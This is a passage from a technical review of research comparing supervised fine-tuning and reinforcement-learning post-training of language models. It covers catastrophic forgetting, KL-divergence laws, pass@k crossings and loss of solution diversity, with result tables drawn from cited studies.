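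In the first simulation, the model was a single bell curve that started near the old peak. Training stopped once the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. By then, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. The model therefore forgot slightly less under forward KL, which is the textbook result.

In the second simulation, the model had two peaks, a larger one near the old peak and a smaller one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the smaller peak to 3.5 and barely changed the larger one. Forward KL first stretched the smaller peak and then took probability from the larger one to cover the new data, so the overlap with the old peak fell by 0.12. A lower learning rate prevented this drop, but the model then failed to learn the new peak.

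Training with forward KL used samples only from the new peak, so nothing in the data kept the old one in place. Training with reverse KL used the model's own samples, most of which came from the old peak. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles the second case, since it already has many separate behaviours and can adjust one of them. This is plausible for tasks close to ones the model can already do, but when they started the smaller peak further from its destination, training with reverse KL also caused forgetting.

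### Gains and drops

In the language-model experiments in *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues trained on one task at a time, choosing from instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested on the other two tasks, mathematics problems and two safety tests. The table shows the gain on the trained task followed by the average drop on the rest, in percentage points, with a negative drop meaning an improvement. The responses used for SFT came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

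| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
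| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On instruction following, SFT gained more than GRPO but caused larger drops on other tasks. On Countdown, it gained less and still caused larger drops. Some of the damage may not be lost knowledge. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to exactly zero, while after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles it was 42.0%. The fall to zero looks more like the result of a model now answering everything in the wrong style.

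Training on the model's own outputs did not by itself prevent forgetting, since rejection-sampling fine-tuning on responses drawn once from the starting model also caused severe forgetting. When Chen and colleagues instead drew new responses at the start of every epoch, two Qwen models matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT on instruction following and general knowledge, with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run also caused little forgetting, but its gains were slightly smaller than GRPO's.

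The failure of the one-off version conflicts with the distance account. By the lemma, filtering the starting model's answers gives the nearest distribution that is always right, so training on the filtered answers should cause the least forgetting, as the oracle did in the toy network. Sampling probably explains the conflict. The toy network had only ten labels, so a data set could represent their probabilities properly. Here each prompt had at most five responses, hundreds of tokens long in some tasks, and a model trained on them repeatedly learns those particular texts instead of the distribution behind them. New samples every epoch would limit that. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by drawing several hundred responses per prompt from the starting model and training on each one once.

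### Exceptions to the law

An appendix to *Retaining by Doing* checks the forgetting law on two smaller models. Across all the runs, KL(start‖trained) and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52. GRPO always had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop, which fits the law. Within SFT, the pattern breaks down:

| Model and task | Once-sampled own responses: drop / KL | Responses from the larger model: drop / KL |
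|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction following | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction following | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 |

In four of the six rows, the model that moved further forgot less, though some of the differences are small and Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Comparisons between tasks seem to fit the law even less well. GRPO on Countdown took the Llama model to a KL of 70.6 without any drop, while the Qwen model lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0. But the law relates runs on the same new task, so a different curve for each task would not contradict it. Different curves would make the law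 much less useful, because the divergence alone would not be enough to tell how much a model had forgotten.

Later tests also gave mixed results. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness scores fell as models moved further from their starting point during training on primary-school mathematics. Larger models lost less, so distance was not the only factor. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one data set, but the correlation was often negative on a data set of biomedical questions. Each correlation is based on six models, which is too few to be strong evidence either way.

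*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models whose outputs had drifted almost equally far from the starting model's. The model trained with aggressive SFT retained 83% of its earlier performance, while the one that learned from a teacher's corrections to its own outputs retained 95%. The paper measured drift by maximum mean discrepancy rather than KL divergence, so the result is stronger evidence against distance in general as a predictor of retained performance than against the KL law in particular.

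Correct demonstrations can still do damage if they also teach a preference among right answers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier with several right labels per class, as in the parity task. SFT fits the demonstrator's preference among these labels, which can move the boundary between right and wrong on earlier tasks. Exact policy gradients avoid this if the model starts with equal probability on all the right labels, because nothing then favours one over another. On the four-answer prompt, the model starts with more probability on B than on C, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

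### The advantage estimator as a rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, reported the same gap but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which processes images as well as text, on seven tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 under GRPO. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after SFT but was 48.3% after GRPO. Training on all seven tasks at once with SFT gave 33.2%, so training in sequence was not the main cause of the drop on MMLU-Pro.

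Their explanation concerns the size of each update. They define the forgetting risk of an update as its squared size, with each parameter weighted by how strongly it affects the model's outputs on old tasks. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove:

average risk of a reinforcement learning update ≈ variance of the reward × risk of an SFT update

The variance of rewards between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25. For the four-answer prompt it is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25, and it approaches zero as the model becomes reliably right or wrong. The model would then forget less under reinforcement learning because the advantage makes the updates smaller.

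The proof uses the plain advantage, the reward minus a baseline. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which brings the average squared advantage to 1 and cancels the variance factor. If that factor reduced forgetting, GRPO should forget more than RLOO, a similar method without the division. In the experiments of Lai and colleagues, forgetting was nearly equal, at 2.3 points for GRPO and 2.1 for RLOO. The AdamW optimiser further weakens the argument from update size because it largely cancels the overall scale of gradients.

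The controls in the other two studies are also relevant here. For 1–0 REINFORCE, the average squared weight equals the success rate. At 95% accuracy that is 0.95, compared with a reward variance of about 0.05, so by this account it should forget much more than a method with a baseline. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it behaved like GRPO. Chen and colleagues similarly found that REINFORCE's drops stayed mostly close to GRPO's. But REINFORCE also learned far less in some runs, which gave it less opportunity to forget. On Countdown, it gained 7.5 points where GRPO gained 60.4. The chemistry test is stronger evidence against this account because it compares the methods at equal accuracy.

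An explicit KL penalty does not seem to explain why reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues ran GRPO without one, and the model still forgot little. When Lai and colleagues removed the penalty, average accuracy fell from 60.0% to 59.5%, though training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference except in Llama models trained on instruction following. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), forgetting under GRPO was 20.0% with the penalty and 22.9% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

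### Learning rate

Lai and colleagues gave SFT a learning rate ten times as high as they gave GRPO. How much of the gap does that explain?

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested the effect of the source of the responses while keeping nearly everything else fixed. They used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities on text that either model can write. They independently varied which model wrote the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, on medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks.

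How much the student forgot depended mainly on the learning rate. At 10⁻⁵, average performance on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of the text's source. In a finer sweep on Countdown, text from the teacher caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every matched comparison. With forward KL, lowering the rate barely reduced accuracy on the new task, which stayed between 71% and 73% throughout.

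This is the best-controlled evidence against the idea that training on a model's own text protects it from forgetting, but it tests only part of that idea, because the teacher still sets the target at every token when the student writes the text. In GRPO, the model's own samples determine both the contexts and the responses that gain probability. Both kinds of distillation pull the student towards the same teacher, so similar forgetting is roughly what *RL's Razor* would predict. *RL's Razor* found that SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model causes as little forgetting as the RL training did.

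The learning rate can't explain every result either. Shenfeld and colleagues swept it for both methods, although their lowest rate for SFT was also 10⁻⁵. Chen and colleagues list a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3.1-8B, and that model still lost 38.5 points after SFT on general knowledge. When they lowered the rate for a smaller model, it forgot less but no longer reached the same accuracy, even with more epochs. Piskorz and colleagues did reach full accuracy at a low rate, perhaps because matching a teacher's whole distribution gives more information per token than imitating its text.

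Their study did find one advantage for text written by the student, which improved results on harder versions of Countdown under both KL directions. This advantage did not reliably persist after a later round of reinforcement learning.

### Forgetting over a sequence of tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests were too easy, because many used data sets published years before the model, which it may have seen in pretraining. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B in sequence on five image-and-text tasks released in 2025, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy in percent. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

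| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning clearly causes forgetting here, but less than SFT does. The same held for the model's general abilities, where its average over eleven other benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 44.9% after SFT and to 53.1% after GRPO. The title contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning is immune to forgetting, not the weaker claim that it causes less forgetting than SFT.

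Luo and colleagues say that the usual KL penalty does not reliably help, because it limits change on prompts from the new task while the damage happens on the old ones. For this model it did help, cutting the fall from 10.9 to 6.5 points. Their theoretical point is sound all the same. They prove a bound on how much average reward an old task can lose:

loss ≤ B × √(H/2 × average KL(old‖new) per token, on the old task's prompts)

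Here B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum response length in tokens. If the old and new prompts are very different, a small divergence on the new ones doesn't guarantee a small divergence on the old ones. The forgetting law uses the new task's prompts as a stand-in for the old ones, which may be why it holds in some experiments and fails in others. The bound is also loose. With responses of up to 1,000 tokens and rewards from 0 to 1, it allows the whole reward to be lost at an average divergence of 0.002 per token.

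The paper's own method, CPO, adds a penalty for changing the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. Applying the penalty to an equal number of random parameters instead gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, barely better than GSPO. CPO also had much lower divergence than GSPO on old prompts. Both methods learned from fresh samples, so fresh samples alone do not keep a model close to its earlier behaviour on other tasks.

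### GRPO against rejection-sampling fine-tuning

If fresh samples explain the difference between the methods, rejection-sampling fine-tuning should become more like GRPO as it draws new samples more often. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested this by looking at how models learn a new task, not at how much they forget. In the task, a synthetic counting problem, the model filters and transforms a range of integers step by step, then reports a single number such as a sum or a median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 prompts, with three runs per method, and wrote down the main predictions before training.

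Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trained on the correct responses among the 192 that the starting model produced for each prompt. Nine settings were tried for this method on each prompt set, while GRPO used a single recipe from earlier work. The starting model solved 67.3% of the test problems.

| Training prompts | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, % | GRPO, % | Gap, points | Gap in the worst case for GRPO |
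|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| 73 that the starting model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 7.8 |

The last column accounts for responses that reached the length limit, which scored zero. The GRPO models wrote longer solutions and reached the limit more often. The worst case for GRPO counts every cut-off response as right for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and wrong for GRPO, and GRPO still leads. On a harder test set, the limit cut off between 20% and 55% of GRPO's responses, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set.

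Choosing prompts on which the starting model had mixed success did not help rejection-sampling fine-tuning. This counts against the view that GRPO's advantage comes from ignoring prompts that are always or never solved. Drawing new samples from the latest model in each round helped a little. After three rounds of training on the 73 prompts, accuracy on the test problems reached 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap.

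The 30% figure is uncertain. Running the same model on a different machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points, and the three single-round runs all shared one set of samples, so the differences between them understate the variation. The repeated version also trained on more responses for more steps. The remaining 70% covers everything else that differed. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, learned from wrong answers, used a higher learning rate and drew more samples for these prompts.

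The baseline kept every correct response, so easy prompts dominated its training data. In the mixed set, only 595 of 7,961 training responses came from hard prompts, but most of GRPO's gain on that set came from hard problems. Capping the number of responses per prompt might have narrowed the gap.

Chaudhry did not run 1–0 REINFORCE, the version that draws new samples at every step. In the chemistry test, 1–0 REINFORCE kept up with GRPO, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments, REINFORCE fell well behind GRPO on most tasks. Both studies found little forgetting with either method. The evidence so far suggests that GRPO's use of wrong answers and group averages affects how fast a model learns more than how much it forgets.

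## Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of outputs

A model can keep its old skills after reinforcement learning and still give less varied responses on the task it has just learned. Researchers often call this a loss of diversity, but they measure four different things. Token entropy can fall, which means the model concentrates its probability on fewer next tokens. The model can use fewer distinct wordings, or fewer solution strategies. It can also fail, even in hundreds of attempts, to solve some problems it could solve before.

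These measures can move independently. Suppose B and C, the two right answers to the four-answer prompt, stand for two methods of solving a problem:

| Model | Entropy, bits | Working methods in use | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.65 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Right answers only, B and C at 2 to 1 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

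Dropping the wrong answers cuts entropy by almost half without losing anything useful. A model that always gives the correct answer B still solves this problem, although it has lost another method that works. Its entropy is the same as that of a model that always gives the wrong answer A.

### Higher accuracy, fewer solvable problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained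 version at k = 128.

To see how the curves can cross, suppose there are two problems, and training raises the chance of solving the first from 0.30 to 0.90 but lowers the chance of solving the second from 0.02 to 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, while average pass@256 falls from almost 1 to 0.61. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern when they counted problems by accuracy. After training, more problems had an accuracy near 100% or of exactly zero, and fewer had a low but nonzero accuracy.

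They also trained their own models with six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found little difference between the algorithms. Pass@1 after training was always more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so the trained models used only part of what the base model could already do. During one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Lower entropy explains only part of the loss in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. This is surprising because an exact penalty should help keep rare correct answers in their original proportions.

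SFT gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every k (the number of attempts allowed per problem). Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of distillation can add reasoning patterns, while the reinforcement learning they tested only makes existing ones more frequent.

Their most direct evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. They measured the base model's perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on a trained model's responses to two AIME problems. It was as low as on the responses that the base model itself favours. But one very unlikely token has little effect on an average over a long response. In a 500-token response, a single token with probability 0.001 instead of 1 raises perplexity by only 1.4%, yet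 makes the whole response a thousand times less likely.

### Lucky guesses, training time and choice of tasks

With hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem, a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked this by hand on the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six, leaving out one unclear case. The samples are small, but the base models also caught up in programming, where a program is unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing therefore doesn't explain why the curves cross, although it could affect where they cross. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), other researchers reply that reinforcement learning does make valid chains of reasoning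 more common.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and it solved them 23.5% of the time with a single sample. Because it could already solve these problems, a test on them can't show whether reinforcement learning can add solutions.

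Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, present the best evidence that long training can produce new reasoning strategies. They trained a model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything it had seen. Each rule replaces a letter with a string of letters, or that string with the letter. For example, "dff" contracts to "b". The pretraining data contained only steps that apply one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, and it received a reward for a correctly formatted solution that ended in that letter.

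Solutions to the harder problems don't fit into 256 tokens if they apply one rule at a time, so the model needs shortcuts that combine several rules. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After GRPO, the model could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. With rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model improved faster at first and then levelled off.

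The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and those that chain several rules together did not outnumber single-rule steps until about 12,500. A short run would have shown only better use of the old steps.

GRPO also learned to avoid invalid shortcuts, which rejection-sampling fine-tuning kept producing. The paper explains this by deriving that GRPO's push on any feature of a response is proportional to the share of right responses that contain it minus the share of wrong ones that do. Suppose a group has two right and six wrong responses, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the right ones and five of the wrong ones. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, because it appears in 50% of the right responses and 83% of the wrong ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning copies the shortcut along with the rest of the right response.

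The pretrained model had already learned every rule that the shortcuts combine, and the hard problems were hard only because of the length limit. After reinforcement learning, the model combined these rules in ways that it almost never had before. In practice, this goes well beyond making its usual solutions more frequent. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. After GRPO, it found short valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before, and it applied the shortcuts to a type of simplification that training had never required.

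Easier problems probably made this possible. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training finds no correct response to reinforce on the problems that most need new reasoning. In the artificial language, 60% of the training problems could be solved one rule at a time, so the model could earn rewards on those and apply what it learned to the harder ones.

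### Whether the curves really cross

Yang tested how many of the published crossings between trained and base models' pass@k curves were statistically supported. A pass@k curve reuses the same responses at every k, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang compared each trained model with its base model on the same problems and accepted a crossing only if the trained model was clearly ahead at small k and clearly behind at larger k.

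The test was run on nine public models with the usual limits on response length. Four of them came from the study by Yue and colleagues, and the curves for all four visibly crossed. Only one passed, and it failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. The crossings may still be real, because with 1,000 problems the test would detect a crossing as small as the one for ProRL, a model with unusually long training, only 14% of the time.

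The limit on response length can create or hide a crossing between the base and trained models' curves. Base models tend to write longer responses, and a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one base model's responses and 12.2% of those from its trained version, DeepScaleR, and the curves didn't cross. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, those shares fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the crossing passed the test.

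Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 attempts each and the higher limit. The last two columns are calculated from the published differences.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1, points | Lead at k = 128, points | Solved only by base model | Solved only by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
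| AceReason-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

The two smaller models passed the test for a crossing and the two larger ones did not. The models differ in training recipe as well as size, so the table can't show which of these matters. The ProRL paper argued that prolonged training on varied tasks extends what a model can solve. On these mathematics problems, the ProRL model still ended up behind its base model, which weakens the objection that earlier runs were too short. The paper's claim could still be right for other kinds of task.

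### The response curve

To find out where the losses come from, Yang plotted each problem's success rate after training against its rate before. The points don't lie along one curve, as they would if reinforcement learning simply sharpened the distribution, making easy problems easier and hard ones harder. For example, the base model solved two AIME problems at the same rate, 14 times in 128. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Splitting the attempts into two halves gave the same result in each, so this wasn't sampling noise.

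Each starting rate therefore leads to a spread of final rates, which Yang describes with a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns a probability distribution to every starting value. As in the earlier pass@5 example, a wider spread lowers pass@k even when average pass@1 stays the same. If two problems both start at 1% and training moves one to 1.99% and the other to 0.01%, average pass@256 falls from 0.92 to 0.51.

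Once Yang allowed for the spread in ProRL's results, the average hard problem had become easier, although a single curve fitted to those results makes hard problems look as though they generally got harder. Replacing the spread at each starting rate with its average removed ProRL's crossing and moved DeepScaleR's from k = 23 to k = 51.

Yang attributes the crossings to the 2% to 3% of problems that a trained model no longer solves. Removing these problems turns the deficit at k = 128 into a lead. This follows from arithmetic, because the trained model can't trail at k = 128 without problems that only the base model solved. Some of these losses are also due to chance. A trained model that still has a 1-in-128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 128 new attempts 37% of the time. With the lower length limit, ProRL lost 22 problems, and 13 of them remained unsolved after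 4,352 attempts.

The responses to the lost problems are better evidence. Over 99% of these responses ended normally with a final answer. For the two smaller models in the table, more than half of the responses to a lost problem gave the same wrong answer, compared with about a third for equally hard problems that the models still solved. Yang also gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution to nine of the lost problems. ProRL never reached the right answer when given 128 tokens of correct reasoning, and reached it only 17% of the time when given 4,096.

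### GRPO and SFT from one base model

Public models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of training methods, so Yang trained GRPO and SFT models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The four GRPO runs made 100 updates on 8,000 problems, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 responses and two strengths of KL penalty. For SFT, Yang made three passes through the 1,405 of those problems that had written solutions. For the main test, Yang drew 256 responses to each of 3,000 new problems, then 4,096 more to each of the 700 hardest.

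| | Base model | GRPO, four runs | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different final answers per problem | 18.2 | 4.0 to 4.4 | 8.6 |
| Share of the most common answer | 51% | 83% to 85% | 69% |
| First k at which the model trails the base | | 178 to 234 | none up to 4,096 |
| Lead at k = 4,096, problems out of 3,000 | | −17 to −10 | 24 |

The first two rows come from a separate set of 1,000 problems. With one attempt per problem, GRPO with groups of eight scored 23 points higher than the base model and 12 points higher than SFT. GRPO therefore produced the better model for ordinary use, but the SFT model solved more problems when given thousands of attempts. Group size and the strength of the penalty made little difference.

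The GRPO deficits are small. Only the run with groups of eight passed the full test for a crossing, and at k = 4,096 none of the four deficits was clearly different from zero, although SFT's lead was. SFT also more than halved the number of different answers while raising the number of solvable problems, so a drop in answer variety doesn't imply a loss of coverage.

Two things besides the objective could explain SFT's lead. Its training data contained solutions written by someone else, perhaps to problems that the base model could never have solved, whereas GRPO had only the model's own attempts. Responses were also limited to just 3,072 tokens. In another test with that limit, 12.8% of this base model's responses were cut off, so part of the lead might come from finishing within the limit. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues described earlier, SFT lowered pass@8 for a larger model of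 the same family, so it doesn't always help with repeated attempts.

Yang suggests that GRPO strengthens the model's most likely wrong answer whenever a group of sampled answers contains no right one. Such a group can't do this directly, because its answers all receive the same reward and so produce no reward gradient. The strengthening must come from training on other prompts, which changes parameters they share with the problem the model can no longer solve.

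Before drawing the extra responses, Yang used the first 256 responses per problem to predict the results at k = 4,096. The predictions had the wrong sign for SFT and for one GRPO run. Success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 usually give identical results in 256 attempts but very different results in 4,096.

### How few token choices change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures where in a response reinforcement learning changes the distribution, which pass@k does not show. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one with GRPO (SimpleRL) and one with DAPO. At each position in the trained model's responses, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. This is a symmetric relative of KL that averages the divergence of each distribution from their midpoint.

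SimpleRL's distribution was almost the same as the base model's at more than 98% of positions. DAPO, which has no KL penalty and a higher upper clipping limit, had almost the same distribution as the base model at 83% of positions. SFT of the same base model changed the distribution at many more positions, throughout the response.

Even where the distributions clearly differed, the trained models' top token was usually one that the base model already ranked highly. At these positions, about 30% of the trained models' top tokens were also the base model's top token, and more than 80% for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL were among its top three. The base model gave a probability below 0.01 to only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens there, and to almost none of SimpleRL's.

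To test whether these few positions matter, Meng and colleagues let one model write the response and took the next token from the other model wherever the two distributions differed enough. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME and counts only swaps that changed the token.

| Model writing the response | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
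| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 | over 25 |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 | over 44 |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 | under 8.5 |

A few dozen tokens account for SimpleRL's whole gain. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were swapped, so no single choice was decisive. Most of the substituted tokens looked harmless, and a reader would often have seen them as interchangeable.

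The base model may still have been unlikely to find the same solutions on its own. The trained model picked the tokens, and finding where to swap them in required running both models at every step. A series of individually plausible choices can also be very improbable as a whole. If a solution depended on 38 particular tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, the base model would produce all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Real problems allow many routes to an answer, so the true odds are far better, but showing that each token was already likely is a much weaker result than showing that the whole solution was. The shortcuts in the artificial language show the same gap between knowing the steps and knowing the solution.

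How entropy changes depends on the training method and its settings. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found that entropy fell during GRPO training that started from an SFT model. Tomihari attributes the fall partly to similar hidden vectors across contexts, which let an update in one context strengthen the same token in others. Meng and colleagues found that entropy stayed higher in a DAPO run with an upper clipping limit of 0.28 than in one with a limit of 0.2. SFT can also lower entropy. At the positions where SFT changed Meng and colleagues' model most, its next-token distribution was much more concentrated than the base model's, the opposite of the result in the solver experiment.

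### Reasoning paths and the case for running SFT first

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, counted the distinct wordings among 256 responses per problem, mostly on competition mathematics, from public models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They grouped responses that shared enough short runs of characters, then counted the groups separately for right and wrong responses.

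Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of wrong groups and also reduced the number of right ones, while SFT increased the number of right groups and left the wrong ones in place. A second analysis sorted individual sentences into 2,000 types. After reinforcement learning, the models relied on fewer types, and frequency fell about 2.5 times as fast from the most common type to the rarest as it had before training. After SFT, it fell about a third as fast as before.

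The counts partly reflect accuracy, because a model that gives more correct responses has more of them to sort into groups, and fewer wrong ones. This makes the increase in groups of correct responses after SFT less striking. The decrease after reinforcement learning is more striking, since these models gave more correct responses and still had fewer groups of them. Matsutani and colleagues say that the loss of correct paths explains why base models catch up at large k, but the loss alone isn't enough to show this, because a problem stays solvable as long as one correct path keeps a reasonable probability.

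Their results suggest a reason to run SFT before reinforcement learning: SFT adds correct paths, and reinforcement learning then removes incorrect ones. However, the SFT models had all learned from DeepSeek-R1, so the new paths may come more from the teacher than from the SFT objective. SFT on a model's own responses would lack this source of new methods.

*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a more controlled test of this idea, using arithmetic problems that a model can solve by reasoning forwards or backwards. One SFT data set contained only forward reasoning, another only backward reasoning, and a third a random mixture. After SFT on the mixture, the model chose a method at random and was often wrong. Reinforcement learning quickly taught it to match the method to the type of problem. When the SFT data contained only one method, reinforcement learning improved the model on problems that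 suited that method and hardly at all on the others.

Here reinforcement learning only selected among strategies the model had learned from SFT, whereas in the artificial language it produced new ones. This may be because the shortcuts in the artificial language combined steps the model already knew, while a model that has seen only forward reasoning has no steps it can combine into backward reasoning.

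### Strategy collapse

A model that keeps training may lose accuracy as well as its rarest solutions. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. Accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. Neither a KL penalty nor a Jensen–Shannon divergence penalty prevented the drop.

They attribute the drop to a loss of strategies. They count two responses as sharing a strategy if reinforcing one during training makes the other more likely, and if updates on other responses affect both in nearly the same way. On a set of mathematics problems, this grouping largely matched the solution methods that another language model identified.

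Their argument rests on two theorems. The first states that, under certain conditions on the learning rate, clipping and response length, training puts nearly all the probability for a prompt on a single strategy while accuracy is strictly between 0% and 100%. The second states that useful accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies across the test set. Training would then eliminate strategies needed to meet that minimum, and accuracy would collapse.

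Concentration alone does not lower accuracy, since a model that always answers B on the four-answer prompt is still right every time. Accuracy falls only if the surviving strategy is a bad one, or if the model applies a strategy that suits one prompt to prompts where it fails. In the experiments, science questions with four answer options were an exception. Huang and colleagues say strategies can concentrate on these questions without a collapse, because their second theorem requires a wide range of possible answers.

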